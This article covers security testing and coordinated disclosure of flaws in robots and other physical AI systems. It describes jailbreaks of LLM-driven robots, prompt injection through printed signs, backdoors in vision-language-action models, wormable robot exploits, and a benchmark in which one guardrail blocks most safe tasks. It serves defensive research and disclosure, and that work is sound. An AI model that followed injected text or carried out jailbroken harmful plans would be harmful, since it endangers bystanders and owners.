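# Testing and Disclosing Security Flaws in Robots and Other Physical AI Systems

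## Physical AI systems, security flaws and disclosure: the background

A physical AI system is a machine whose movements an AI model at least partly chooses or directs. Examples include delivery robots, drones, self-driving cars, four-legged inspection robots and humanoids. Researchers often call these systems "embodied AI". Often, one company manufactures the machine and issues its updates, while a separate model provider supplies the AI model, sometimes as a cloud service.

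Security researchers attack these machines to find weaknesses before criminals do. They then have to decide whom to tell, how soon and in how much detail. This step is called disclosure, and people in computer security have argued about it for more than twenty years, mostly over ordinary software. Robots add a complication because a digital flaw can pass through perception, decision-making and control and cause physical harm. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in embodied AI, describes this as a larger "threat surface".

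### From a spoken command to a moving leg

The Unitree Go2, a robot dog that sold for as little as $3,500 in 2024, is a useful example because several research teams have studied it. Robey's *Jailbreaking your friendly, garden-variety, bomb-carrying robot dog* describes how the 2024 version handled a spoken request, such as to walk forward one metre. The owner speaks into a phone app, speech recognition turns the sound into text, and the text goes over the internet to a language model from OpenAI, together with a system prompt. The system prompt is a standing set of instructions that gives the robot a name and a character and lists the functions the model may call. These include walking a given distance, turning, sitting, taking a photograph, and switching obstacle avoidance on or off. The model returns a reply for the owner and a short block of code that calls one or more of the functions,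 which software then extracts and runs.

*What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a planning and control layer between the model's output and the motors. This layer turns a goal into a motion plan and the plan into control signals, allowing for the machine's dynamics. Cameras, laser rangefinders and joint sensors then measure the result, and the system uses these measurements in its next decision.

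Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, write the whole loop as a chain, given here without its time indices:

(u, m, o) → s → h → p → a → r → x

Here u is the user's task, m is the stored memory and retrieved information, and o is the raw sensor readings. From these the system produces, in order, a structured description of the world (s), the model's intermediate reasoning (h), a plan (p) and an executable action (a). As the robot executes the action, r is the robot's state and x is the state of its surroundings, which produces the next o. Some newer robots run on a vision-language-action model, a single network that turns images and words almost directly into motor commands. In those robots s, h and p may never appear in readable form, so there may be no written plan to check before the robot moves.

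### Where an attacker can enter

Liu and colleagues divide this loop into twelve attack surfaces and classify each attack by where the attacker first makes something untrustworthy, rather than by the final damage. A robot that hits a person because of a forged sign looks the same from the outside as one that does so because of a stolen password, but the two need different repairs. For a machine like the Go2, the main openings are the prompt, the scene in front of the camera, the wireless link, the cloud account and the update file.

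Anyone who can speak or type to the robot can attempt a jailbreak, an input that makes an AI model carry out a request its developers trained it to refuse. Robey's attacks caused harmful behaviour in all three systems tested, including the Go2.

A less obvious way to attack a machine is through the scene it observes, which requires no access to the machine itself. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) placed printed signs in view of drones and vehicles whose models read text, and the signs redirected the machines. In their illustration of the danger, someone holds up a sign to a police drone that is following a getaway car, and the drone abandons the chase, reboots and falls to the ground. The camera works correctly, but the drone follows the words on the sign as if they were an order. Liu and colleagues distinguish this from attacks that corrupt the sensor signal itself, for example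 with patterned patches or light. More robust perception helps against a corrupted image, but not against a sign that the robot has read correctly.

Wireless links pose the greatest risk where many machines share one design. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* reported a flaw that Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre found in the Bluetooth connection used to set up several four-legged and humanoid Unitree models. The flaw gave attackers complete control of a robot, and the researchers called it "wormable", meaning one infected robot could find and infect others in radio range without human help. OODA Loop's *Single voice command exposes humanoid robots to hijacking and cascading attacks* reported that contestants at GEEKCon, a hacking event in Shanghai, showed compromised robots passing an attack to other robots.

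*Beyond Model Jailbreak* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025), the most complete public study of the Go2's own defences, covers both the cloud account and the update file. Weak ownership checks in the cloud service let an attacker claim a new robot or cancel the rightful owner's registration. An unprotected hardware port let anyone with physical access to the robot copy its firmware (the software stored in the device) and write back an altered version. Firmware runs beneath every other protection, so the owner has no reliable way to notice tampering. Model files carry a similar risk, because an attacker who can alter the training data or a downloaded add-on can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular word, object or situation triggers it.

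Research may not focus on the parts of robots that are weakest. Of the 58 attack records that Liu and colleagues collected up to August 2026, 29 involved sensors and perception and 29 involved the interface that turns the model's output into action (one record can count under several headings). Networking was among the areas that had received little study. Yet only one of the ten flaws that Huang and colleagues found in the Go2 was in the AI model. The other nine were in the setup process, the phone app, the cloud service, the login and the hardware, so a tester who examined only the robot's language model would have missed most of the flaws. One robot is too little evidence for a general rule, and Liu and colleagues warn that counts of papers show how much attention a topic gets, not how dangerous it is.

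### Flaw, exploit, patch

Specialists usually call a security flaw a vulnerability. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which has handled reports of security flaws since 1988, defines a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviours that lets someone violate a security policy, whether or not the policy is written down. An exploit is software that uses a flaw to achieve some effect. A proof of concept is code or a demonstration showing that a flaw can be used. It may do no harm itself, but an attacker can often learn from it.

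A CVE identifier is the number a flaw receives in a public catalogue, so that people discussing it know they mean the same flaw. GCVE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025) is the entry for a flaw in the wireless setup of the Go2 and three other Unitree models that share firmware. It gives the flaw's type (command injection) and effect (an attacker can run commands with full privileges), and states that a proof of concept exists. A separate score measures how dangerous a flaw is.

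A patch is an update that removes a flaw. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) places the release of a patch in the middle of the disclosure process, because owners still have to install it. A coordinator is a neutral body that passes reports between researchers and manufacturers and helps when several companies have to act together. CERT/CC and some national cyber security agencies do this work. Specialised bodies have also begun to appear. One is the security company VicOne, whose *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* covers robots, their control logic and the simulators that developers use to validate them. VicOne undertakes to reproduce a reported flaw, reserve a CVE identifier, work with the manufacturer on a fix and then publish. The policy excludes products marked as end-of-life, which can exclude old robots still in use.

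### Flaws a patch can close, and flaws that appear as a rate

Command injection is a kind of flaw that programmers understand well. It occurs when software takes a piece of data, such as a network name, and runs part of it as an instruction. Programmers fix it by ensuring that the software never treats that data as a command. Shared passwords, missing identity checks and unprotected ports are also conventional flaws. Each has a definite cause that an engineer can find and remove, although a hardware flaw may take more than a software update to fix.

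Tricking a language model with text in its surroundings is usually called prompt injection, and it is easily compared to SQL injection. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025 that this comparison is dangerous. A database has a real difference between instructions and data that a repair can enforce, while a language model just receives one stream of text and predicts what comes next. Filters and extra training make an attack less likely to work, but there is a good chance that nothing will ever rule it out.

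The standard measure of a model flaw is therefore the attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed. Burbano and colleagues reported rates in simulation of up to 95.5 per cent against a system that tracks objects from the air, 81.8 per cent against a driving model and 72.8 per cent against a drone choosing where to land. Their best results on a real robotic vehicle were at least 87 per cent. Small details affected the outcome. In one street scene, the driving model correctly stopped for pedestrians despite a misleading sign, but drove on when the same word appeared in different colours.

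An update can lower such a rate without making the machine safe. If a fix cut the rate to 5 per cent, an attacker who could make twenty independent attempts would still have about a 64 per cent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of succeeding at least once. A low rate can also hide a backdoor. Backdoors are designed to leave normal performance intact, so ordinary tests may show a failure rate close to zero until the trigger appears.

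It is also harder to say what counts as a failure. Robey points out that the same command to walk forward is harmless in an empty room and dangerous with a person in the way. Ma and colleagues build on this to argue that many breakdowns arise where the language model meets the conventional engineering, rather than from a fault in either. A sensible plan may ignore friction, force or timing, or small errors may grow with each pass round the loop. This is a fair objection to dividing flaws neatly into two families, but the division is still useful for disclosure because researchers can use it to decide what sort of remedy to ask for. For model flaws, David C advises limiting the damage with fixed rules outside the model. On the Go2, that might mean removing the obstacle-avoidance switch from the functions the model can call. The model would be just as easy to fool, but an attacker could do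 less by fooling it.

It is also not always clear who should receive the report. CERT/CC once published a notice that all classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, are vulnerable to deliberately misleading inputs. Its staff then had to ask whom to contact. The inventors of the method had not deployed it in any product, and nobody had a list of the companies that used it in theirs.

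### Publish, coordinate or keep silent

Full disclosure means publishing everything known about a flaw at once, including any proof of concept. The manufacturer typically gets less than a day's warning, according to CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?*. Supporters argue that owners deserve to know their machines are open to attack, that owners can then demand a repair or buy something else, and that publicity makes manufacturers work faster.

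At the other extreme, the finder and the manufacturer keep the flaw private for good, sometimes under a non-disclosure agreement. The main argument for this is that publication helps attackers, and that a manufacturer able to reach all its customers can protect them without publishing the flaw. Some companies also want to guard trade secrets or avoid bad press. The weakness is that someone else can find the same flaw, and CERT/CC tells those handling a case to expect this.

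Coordinated disclosure lies between the two. The researcher first tells those who can fix the flaw, directly or through a coordinator, and proposes a date for publication. Until then the flaw is under embargo, meaning that those who know about it keep it from the public. If the manufacturer never answers, the researcher may still publish when the embargo ends. The publication can include full details, or only a warning and protective advice, with the proof of concept held back. CERT/CC regards coordination as the best balance between the public's right to know and the risk of helping attackers.

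That risk is the central issue, and the early evidence for it was largely testimony. Microsoft's *Announcing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010) asserted that the probability of attack "rises significantly" once details are public, citing ten years of the company's experience but no figures. Microsoft also had an interest in getting more time to fix flaws. Advocates of full disclosure could reply that attackers may already know about a flaw, and Microsoft conceded that limited attacks might be going on unnoticed.

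Many people still call the middle position "responsible disclosure", a phrase that goes back at least to a draft standard Steve Christey and Chris Wysopal wrote in 2002. By 2010 Wysopal thought the word "responsible" was "too loaded", as Katie Moussouris quoted him in Microsoft's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010). She credited Jake Kouns of the Open Security Foundation with introducing her to the replacement, "coordinated". The objection is that "responsible" passes judgement before anyone has looked at the facts. Manufacturers call it irresponsible to publish before a patch exists, while researchers call it irresponsible to leave a known flaw open for months, and using the word doesn't settle who is right. "Coordinated" only describes what the parties have to do. OpenSSF's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* prefers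 it for much the same reason, since at least two sides with different interests need to work together.

CERT/CC treats the two terms as names for the same practice, but Microsoft's version made one substantive change. It allowed publication before a patch if attacks had already begun, a condition outsiders can check.

### What physical harm changes

All three positions grew up around products whose users could, in principle, install an update or stop using them. Robots also endanger people who are not users. In December 2025, a researcher at the security firm Darknavy took over a Unitree humanoid in about a minute in front of a journalist. *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* (Qiao, 2025) reports that the machine stopped responding to its controller and rushed at the reporter, swinging its fist. The same article mentions a robot dog that ran into children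 at a Beijing trade show, apparently without a hacker involved. Those children had not bought the robot or accepted its terms of use, and no security notice would have reached them. This weakens the argument that full disclosure lets people protect themselves, because disclosure mostly helps owners. It also weakens the case for silence, which leaves bystanders entirely dependent on a manufacturer they have no dealings with.

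An injury such as a crushed hand can also be permanent, whereas a company can usually restore lost data from a backup. A delay in fixing a flaw that might be tolerable for office software can therefore be too long for a machine with motors.

But that period tends to be longer for machines. CERT/CC says that fixing an embedded device may require a firmware upgrade or even physical replacement, and that neither can be expected quickly, "if at all". Many such devices have no secure automatic updates. IEEE Spectrum found that the Unitree flaws were still in the firmware on 20 September 2025, when the exploit was already public. Some of the delay is organisational. According to Qiao, Unitree set up a security department only in the second half of 2025, and at least two other Chinese robot makers had none by December.

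When no patch exists, the usual stopgap is to turn the product off, but with a moving machine that can be dangerous or impossible. A drone that shuts down in flight will fall to the ground. The humanoid in the Darknavy demonstration ignored the device meant to command it, and Liu and colleagues list the stopping function among an attacker's possible targets. Even owners who can safely park the machine may find it hard to do without it. CERT/CC recalls that its 2004 advice to use a different web browser caused controversy, and asks readers to imagine being told today to "drive a different car".

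## Testing in simulation and knowing what the result proves

An attack on a moving machine can injure someone, so researchers usually try it first in simulation, though this makes the result harder to interpret. If a simulated robot arm follows an order to strike a simulated person, the researcher learns something about the language model that planned the strike. That result alone doesn't establish whether the real arm could have reached the person or how hard it would have hit. A manufacturer who receives the report will want to know about both the model's behavior and the arm's physical capabilities.

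### From recorded data to a real machine

The cheapest tests use recorded data instead of a running robot. The researcher gives the AI model stored camera images or written instructions and examines its output. *Predictive Red Teaming* (2025) describes a method for robots that steer by camera. Software edits real images from the robot's camera, for example by adding a rubbish bin to the scene, and then predicts how well the robot would perform. Tests on recorded data can show that a model accepts a request it should refuse, but not what would happen next, because a robot's first movement changes what its camera sees, while a recording stays the same.

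A simulator restores that feedback. In a virtual house or street, each action changes the scene, and the model bases its next decision on the result. Researchers can repeat a scene exactly, alter one detail at a time and crash as often as they like. But the test is only as good as the simulator's representation of the conditions that matter to the attack. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026) argue in *AI Sandboxes* that a driving simulator's rain setting, for example, provides evidence about driving in rain only after someone has measured how the sensors and controls respond to it.

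A digital twin is a simulation that matches one machine and its surroundings, usually using data from them. With a twin of a warehouse, a researcher can simulate an attack in that warehouse's layout or replay a real incident. If someone recalibrates a sensor or changes the data feed, the twin may no longer match the machine but still look current. Researchers can use a twin at any stage of testing, but it is most useful after a general simulator has shown that an attack is worth pursuing.

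The next step is software-in-the-loop testing, which runs the robot's real control software, including its interfaces and message queues, with simulated motors. Most of the flaws that Huang and colleagues found in the Go2 were outside its AI model, where a simple simulator would miss them. Because the software still runs on an ordinary computer, its timing in the test may not match its timing on the robot's own processor. Hardware-in-the-loop testing adds real parts, such as a controller board or a gripper on a stand, so a bad command can cause physical damage.

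Only tests on a complete machine show how all the parts behave together around real objects and people. The earlier tests are still needed because hardware trials are slow and few, and testers cannot recover a software timing error from a field trial if nobody logged it.

### The AI Sandboxes framework

In computer security, a sandbox limits what an untrusted program can reach. AI researchers also use the word for simulators, digital twins and supervised trials, so the name alone tells a reader very little about what a test has established. Singh and colleagues, who work at Fujitsu Research of Europe, define an AI sandbox as a controlled and instrumented environment for testing an AI system under bounded risk. It must have ways to isolate the system, monitor it, intervene and keep evidence. A simulator without these does not count. They write the whole arrangement as

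S = (U, E, B, C, M, I, A, R)

and illustrate it with a warehouse robot on a test stand. U is the robot's controller and E is the model of the warehouse. B is the boundary, here a separate network and a guarded work area. C is what the experimenter can vary, such as where objects lie and how late messages arrive. M records forces and the timing of commands, and I is a safety relay that trips if contact exceeds a set limit. A is the saved evidence, including the software version and the gripper's calibration. R is the remaining risk, which in this case includes contact with people, because the test never represented it.

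The framework has five types of sandbox, and one test can combine several:

- Simulation-based sandboxes allow safe, repeatable variation, but people tend to claim too much for the results.
- Digital-twin sandboxes add data from a real machine, along with a connection that an attacker might use.
- Adversarial or security sandboxes are contained settings for attacks and faults. They often leave out the physical consequences.
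- Regulatory sandboxes are trials under an authority's supervision, which outsiders may mistake for certification.
- Agent-based sandboxes let software agents use tools, websites and accounts, usually without the legal or physical effects those would have outside.

A reviewer judges what a test supports by grading it on fifteen dimensions as strong, moderate, weak, absent or unclear. Each grade applies to a particular claim, so the same simulator can be strong evidence for one claim and weak evidence for another. The last column below gives the grades from one of the framework's worked examples, an AI-controlled robot arm. A dash means the example assigns no grade.

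| Dimension | Question for the reviewer | Robot-arm example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing and world fidelity | Do the sensors, scene and lighting match reality? | – |
| Controllability | Can the tester vary scenes, faults and attacks? | Strong |
| Observability | Do the logs hold what is needed to explain a failure? | Strong |
| Containment | Could harm escape from the test? | – |
| Reproducibility | Can someone else rerun it? | – |
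| Scenario portability | Does a scene run the same way in another tool? | – |
| Timing fidelity | Are delays and deadlines realistic? | Weak |
| Network realism | Does the network behave like the real one? | – |
| Actuator and plant realism | Do motors, and the things they touch, respond realistically? | Weak |
| Hardware and software integration | Does the test include the machine's real software or parts? | – |
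| Transfer evidence | Has anyone compared the results with a real machine? | Moderate |
| Attack and fault injection | Does the test include credible attacks? | Weak |
| Scalability | Can the tester run enough trials? | Strong |
| Openness and auditability | Can outsiders inspect the code, data and logs? | – |
| Governance records | Is there a record of approvals, risks and decisions? | – |

The reviewer then lists the dimensions whose failure would ruin the argument for a claim D. If Rel(D) is that list and e(d) is the grade for dimension d, the highest grade the claim can have is

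L(D) = min e(d), over every d in Rel(D).

In the example, a team tests a robot arm controlled by OpenVLA, an openly available vision-language-action model, on a large set of tasks in the Isaac Lab simulator. It also uses SIMPLER, a method that compares models on matching simulated and real tasks. The success rate is high, and the team wants to claim that the arm can safely share a workspace with people. That claim is weak because it depends on contact forces, the delay between seeing and moving, and behaviour under attack, none of which the team has validated.

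Running a million more simulated trials would not strengthen the claim, because scalability was already graded strong. The team would have to improve all three weak grades, and even then the claim could only be moderate, because the evidence on transfer is moderate. The tests do support a comparison of how models perform on those ordinary tasks under the conditions of the paired test.

The rule is a good check on exaggeration, but it does not measure safety. A grade of moderate does not correspond to a probability, and several moderate weaknesses might combine into a serious one. The result also depends heavily on who lists the necessary dimensions. Singh and colleagues require the choice of dimensions to be justified by the hazards and forbid dropping one because its grade is inconvenient. But they assigned their grades themselves, and the framework would be easier to trust if separate reviewers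 had graded the same tests and agreed.

The rule was written mainly for people who want to claim that a system is safe, but it also applies to someone disclosing a flaw, who makes the opposite claim. A report can say "the model accepts a forbidden request" without evidence about motors, but it needs that evidence to say "an attacker can use this to injure someone." A report that establishes only the first claim should not be worded as if it established the second.

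### Six guardrails in a virtual house

A guardrail is a separate program that inspects a robot's instructions, plans or movements and blocks whatever it classifies as dangerous. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) compared six guardrails in AI2-THOR, a household simulator, across more than 80 floor plans. GPT-4o planned the robot's actions by choosing from 17 ready-made skills, and the researchers repeated the tests with DeepSeek-V3.2.

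The researchers used 300 unsafe instructions, covering ten kinds of hazard such as fire and poisoning, and 300 safe household tasks. They disguised the unsafe instructions with five published jailbreak methods, including the automated method RoboPAIR. They tested two of the guardrails in four versions each, which brought the total number of set-ups to twelve. The table shows some of the results with GPT-4o as percentages.

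| Guardrail | Attacks it never stopped | Unsafe runs that ended in harm | Safe tasks it blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.7 | – |
| AgentSpec | 80.5 | 35.6 | 3.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision, text only, before planning | 40.0 | 20.1 | 2.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision, text only, after planning | 44.4 | 21.2 | 21.7 |
| RoboSafe | 7.2 | 5.8 | 91.0 |

RoboSafe stopped the most attacks, about 93 per cent, but it also stopped 91 per cent of ordinary tasks, so it barely distinguished between the two. Blocking 91 per cent of all instructions at random would have left harm in roughly 4 per cent of unsafe runs (0.09 × 47.7), slightly less than with RoboSafe. The robot completed 11 per cent of its safe tasks with RoboSafe, against 65 per cent with no guardrail. The early version of Llama Guard stopped fewer attacks but was far more selective. It ranked first overall, and RoboSafe ranked last. The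 order of all twelve set-ups was the same for both planning models.

Unexpectedly, giving a guardrail the robot's camera image as well as the text made it worse at stopping attacks. When Llama Guard ran after planning, the share of attacks it never stopped rose from 44 to 66 per cent. Wang and colleagues suggest that a picture full of harmless household objects dilutes the warning signs in the instruction.

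The 47.7 per cent figure needs to be read with care. For some tasks, software compared the final state of the objects with a list of harmful outcomes. For the rest, GPT-4o judged from the robot's actions whether the harm had occurred, so in the main experiment the same model both planned the actions and judged them. The robot also used ready-made skills, which avoid much of the difficulty of gripping and carrying real objects.

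The simulator may also make the defences look better than they would on a real robot. RoboSafe checks each action against the simulator's own record of where everything is, whereas a real robot has to work this out from imperfect sensors. RoboSafe's checks also took almost 23 seconds per task, which doesn't matter in a simulated kitchen but is too long when a real pan is on the hob. The study is good evidence about which filters separate these attacks from normal requests, but weak evidence about how many injuries any of them would prevent in a home.

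### Ready-made attack scenarios

Building attack scenes takes time, and companies have begun to offer them ready-made. In August 2026 VicOne released a free extension for NVIDIA Isaac Sim, a physics-based robot simulator. According to the company's announcement (VicOne, 2026), developers load a model of their robot and its intended task, apply a prepared attack scenario and watch whether the robot departs from the task or leaves its operating limits. They can repeat the test whenever the software or sensors change. The scenarios draw on research into manipulated images, hijacked commands, poisoned AI models and weak network connections.

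The scenarios came partly from a contest that VicOne ran at DEF CON 34, a hacking conference, where 16 teams recorded 25 successful solutions. The Robot Report's *VicOne releases free NVIDIA Isaac Sim cybersecurity extension* (2026) largely repeats the announcement but adds that the contest used two small robot platforms, Reachy Mini and LeKiwi.

VicOne sells a fuller version of the product, so it has an interest in making the danger look large and the tool look useful. It does not give the number of attempts in the contest, so the contest figures are not an attack success rate. More importantly, the announcement does not compare a robot's behaviour in the extension with the same robot's behaviour on a real floor. A developer can reasonably use the tool to find problems early, but passing its scenarios is not evidence that a robot is secure.

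### The same attack in simulation and on hardware

Few researchers have run the same attack both in simulation and on a real robot. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) did so in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* with a patterned ball that disrupts robots when it is in view of their cameras. They developed the pattern entirely in simulation, against two vision-language-action models, RDT and Pi0. They then printed the ball and placed it beside a real two-armed robot during five tasks. RDT's average success rate on the real robot fell from 43.2 to 17.6 per cent, and Pi0's from 60.2 to 28.4 per cent.

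Yang and colleagues calculate that 81 to 82 per cent of the simulated effect carried over to the real robot. That figure compares drops in percentage points, and the real robot had fewer points to lose because it succeeded less often to begin with. But the attack eliminated a slightly larger share of each model's successes on the real robot than in simulation. On the same five tasks, the ball eliminated about 54 per cent of RDT's successes in the simulator's easy setting and 59 per cent on the real robot. For Pi0, the figures were 51 and 53 per cent. Both calculations are correct, but the first alone suggests that the attack was weaker on the real robot.

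Other attacks carried over less predictably from simulation to real robots. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AttackVLA*, tested three on the model π0-fast, first in simulation and then on a real Franka arm. A backdoor meant to make the gripper let go worked in 94 per cent of simulated trials and 20 per cent of real ones. A second backdoor, which makes the arm carry out a whole sequence of actions chosen by the attacker, worked in 48 per cent of simulated trials and 50 per cent of real ones. For a printed patch meant to make tasks fail, the figures were 25 and 42.5 per cent. *AttackVLA* reports that the real results were lower than the simulated ones, but its own averages show a drop only for the first attack.

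The patch result is also less alarming than it looks because Li and colleagues counted every failed task as a success for the attack. On the same arm, the models with the second backdoor completed only 60 per cent of ordinary tasks when no trigger was present. If the unaltered model was about as unreliable, nearly all of the 42.5 per cent could be failures that the patch did not cause. The real tasks also differed from the simulated ones, so hardware does not explain all of the change in the numbers.

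A jailbreak can be split into two steps, getting a harmful request past the model's safeguards and getting the machine to carry it out. *Jailbreaking Embodied LLMs via Action-level Manipulation* (2026) measured both, using GPT-4o. In simulation, 93 per cent of harmful requests got past the safeguards, and the robot completed 78 per cent of those, or 72 per cent of the total. On a real arm, 18 of 20 requests got past the safeguards and 12 were carried out, or 60 per cent of the total.

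With only 20 requests, the true completion rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36 to 81 per cent, so the two results are compatible. The researchers also made the physical task easier by giving the model the coordinates of each object. They used a toy for the human victim and water for the toxic liquid, but described both to the model as the real things. The test therefore supports the claim that the model will plan such an attack on real hardware, but it does not show how often a robot that has to find its own target would succeed.

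Some hardware results have no simulated counterpart. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) reports that a patch cut a real robot's success rate from 72 to 12 per cent on one task and from 58 to 8 per cent on another, with 50 trials in each condition. That is solid evidence that the patch works on that robot, and it matters more to the robot's owner than any figure for transfer.

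Work on ordinary tasks better shows when to trust a simulator. *RESET* (2026) ran the same programs unchanged in simulation and on four robots. Two fixed arms succeeded in 91 and 95 per cent of real trials, close to their simulated rates of 97 and 96 per cent. A Unitree G1 humanoid succeeded in 33 per cent of real trials, against 84 per cent in simulation on the same tasks. A simulator that predicts a fixed arm's performance well may therefore predict a legged robot's poorly.

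*RESET* also recreated individual real trials in the simulator and compared the outcomes one by one. The outcomes matched in 95 per cent of trials on one arm and 90 per cent on another. The second figure is more impressive because chance alone would have produced agreement of only about 66 per cent on that arm. On the first arm, chance would have produced almost 89 per cent, since that arm nearly always succeeded both in simulation and in reality.

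Simulation may be more dependable for comparing models than for predicting absolute success rates. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) used an AI video generator as the simulator and checked it against more than 1,600 real trials. The simulator ranked eight versions of a robot-control model accurately, but its predicted success rates were too low. For someone disclosing a flaw, this suggests that "the attack works better on version A than on version B" is a safer conclusion from simulation than "the attack works 80 per cent of the time".

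### How a simulator can exaggerate or hide danger

A simulator exaggerates danger when it leaves out limits that would stop a real machine, such as the arm's reach, the weight it can lift or the strength of its grip. *LLM4Robot-Bench* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on matching simulated and real tasks. In the real trials, a command that exceeded the arm's limits could trigger a protective stop and end the trial. A simulator without that stop would let the movement continue.

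Real machines also smooth out their movements. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) lists this, along with clutter, image noise and motion blur, among the reasons why patches that fool simulated robots work less well on real ones. In simulation the model's output drives the action almost directly, while on a real robot the smoothing and extra freedom of movement can partly correct a bad decision. The attack still made the real robot fail, but the researchers ran only three trials and judged the results by eye.

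The choice of simulator can have a similar effect. The action-level jailbreak got past the safeguards more than 90 per cent of the time in every simulator its developers compared, but the robot completed noticeably fewer of the harmful tasks in ManiSkill, where controlling the arm is more complicated. A high rate from a simulator with simple ready-made actions is therefore best read as an upper estimate of what the attacker could make that robot do.

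Simulators can also miss dangers, which is the worse error for disclosure because a manufacturer may use a reassuring result to delay a repair. Simulations often leave out people, and Choromanski and colleagues note that physics simulators have trouble with human bodies and soft objects, which are what matter in an injury. Their video simulator could include a person, and it predicted that a robot told to grab a block quickly would touch a human hand lying nearby. When they rebuilt the scene with props, the real robot did the same, with no attacker involved. But the video simulator handles contact with small objects poorly, sometimes makes objects appear from nowhere, and covered only eight seconds at a time.

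Contact and timing are the other main gaps between simulation and reality. Singh and colleagues describe a hypothetical robot arm that passes a large set of simulated tests and then makes unsafe contact in the real world, because the simulation assumed an ideally compliant gripper and perfectly regular timing. An arm that closes on a person's wrist a fraction of a second late, or with more force than the model predicted, would look safe in such a test.

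Whether simulation overstates or understates an attack's success on a real robot depends partly on what the attacker wants. An attack that requires the robot to do something skilful, such as picking up a particular object and carrying it to a person, should be harder on an unreliable real machine, while one that only requires the robot to fail should be easier. The difference could be large, since the humanoid in *RESET* failed two thirds of its real tasks with nobody attacking it. This is only a rough guide, because the gripper backdoor required no skill and its success rate still fell from 94 to 20 per cent on the real arm.

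A control experiment helps separate attacks from ordinary failures. *Alpha* (2026) introduced faults into a simulated robot and ran each scene twice, once with a language model controlling the robot and once with a script that always chose the correct action. When the simulated hardware slipped or the target was out of reach, both failed in the same scenes, so the language model did not cause these failures. A researcher testing an attack can make the same comparison and also run every scene without the attack.

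### Isolating the simulator

A simulated motor cannot hurt anyone, but the computer running the simulation can still reach real systems. The risk is greater when the test includes the robot's real control software, which may hold working credentials for the manufacturer's cloud service. If that software has internet access, it may log in as usual. An attack on the simulated robot could then change a real account or, if a fleet shares credentials, affect someone else's machine.

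The basic precaution is to block outgoing traffic by default and check that the block works. Singh and colleagues also recommend short-lived credentials with narrow permissions, and keeping secrets out of prompts, logs and screenshots. If a test needs a cloud service, a local copy with invented accounts is safer than the live service. A digital twin needs extra care because its link to the real machine may carry commands as well as measurements. A one-way gateway lets data reach the twin but blocks traffic back to the machine.

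Attackers can also target the simulator. A malicious plug-in or downloaded scene may run code on the researcher's computer, or quietly alter the virtual world so that a dangerous robot appears safe. Testers can reduce this risk by using a fixed version of every component, checking where each came from, and trying new plug-ins in isolation first.

Cloud-hosted AI models are harder to isolate. Wang and colleagues kept every robot movement inside AI2-THOR, but GPT-4o is a commercial model that researchers reach through its provider's service. A test of GPT-4o itself can't use a local substitute, so the harmful requests have to leave the sandbox. The provider may also change the model later, making the result impossible to repeat exactly. Researchers should therefore record the model version and date, and include the provider's service when they describe the experiment's boundary.

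Singh and colleagues want evidence that each protection was working during the test, since a diagram shows only the intended set-up. This evidence matters more as testing moves towards hardware, because a delayed message that would only spoil a simulated run can move a real arm once someone connects the motors.

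## Testing attacks on a real machine without hurting anyone

A hardware test is justified when a claim about danger depends on something researchers can learn only from the real machine, such as how hard an arm grips or whether a mower stops in front of an obstacle. Researchers can demonstrate many other flaws without moving the machine, and moving it would add risk but no evidence. For example, they can show that two robots share a password by logging in to both with the motors disconnected, and they can read the plan a language model writes to show that it accepts a dangerous order.

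Testing should start in simulation, even when the claim is about a physical effect. Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, propose searching in simulation for conditions in which a household robot's protection fails, then trying those conditions on a real robot in a controlled space. For the physical stage, they recommend controlled fixtures, harmless substitutes, explicit stopping procedures and a means of emergency intervention that is independent of the robot. Their paper reports no experiments, so this advice is reasoned but has no track record. It is still a sensible starting point, but a security test needs further safeguards because the tester can't trust the machine's own computer.

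### Preparing the machine and the room

The team should attack a machine it owns. This avoids the legal trouble of touching someone else's, and an owner can open the casing, remove parts and accept the risk of breaking the robot. To show that an attack can reach another person's robot, team members can test it on each other's. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) reports that Makris and a colleague did this after finding a hidden remote-access service in a Unitree robot dog.

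The test network should be isolated from the internet and from live cloud services, as a simulator should. Radio connections need separate precautions. In IEEE Spectrum, the robot security researcher Víctor Mayoral-Vilches advised owners of Unitree robots to use only isolated Wi-Fi and to disable Bluetooth, but a team testing a Bluetooth attack has to leave Bluetooth on. If the flaw can spread from robot to robot, as the Unitree one could, the team should test it in a shielded room that blocks radio signals, with every other robot nearby switched off. Some flaws exist only in the manufacturer's live cloud service and can't be tested on an isolated network. For those, the team has to limit its commands to its own account and machine.

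Testers remove anything that cuts, burns or shoots before they power the machine. Switching a blade off in software isn't enough, because the attack may switch it back on. Penn Engineering's *It's Surprisingly Easy to Jailbreak LLM-Driven Robots* mentions a YouTuber who used a voice command to make a robot dog with a flamethrower shoot flames at him. An empty fuel tank and an indicator light would have shown just as well that the robot obeyed. Tsai and colleagues suggest using washable paint and replaceable fabric to test for contamination. They suggest water and a padded moving obstacle to test whether a robot can stop for a person without throwing its load.

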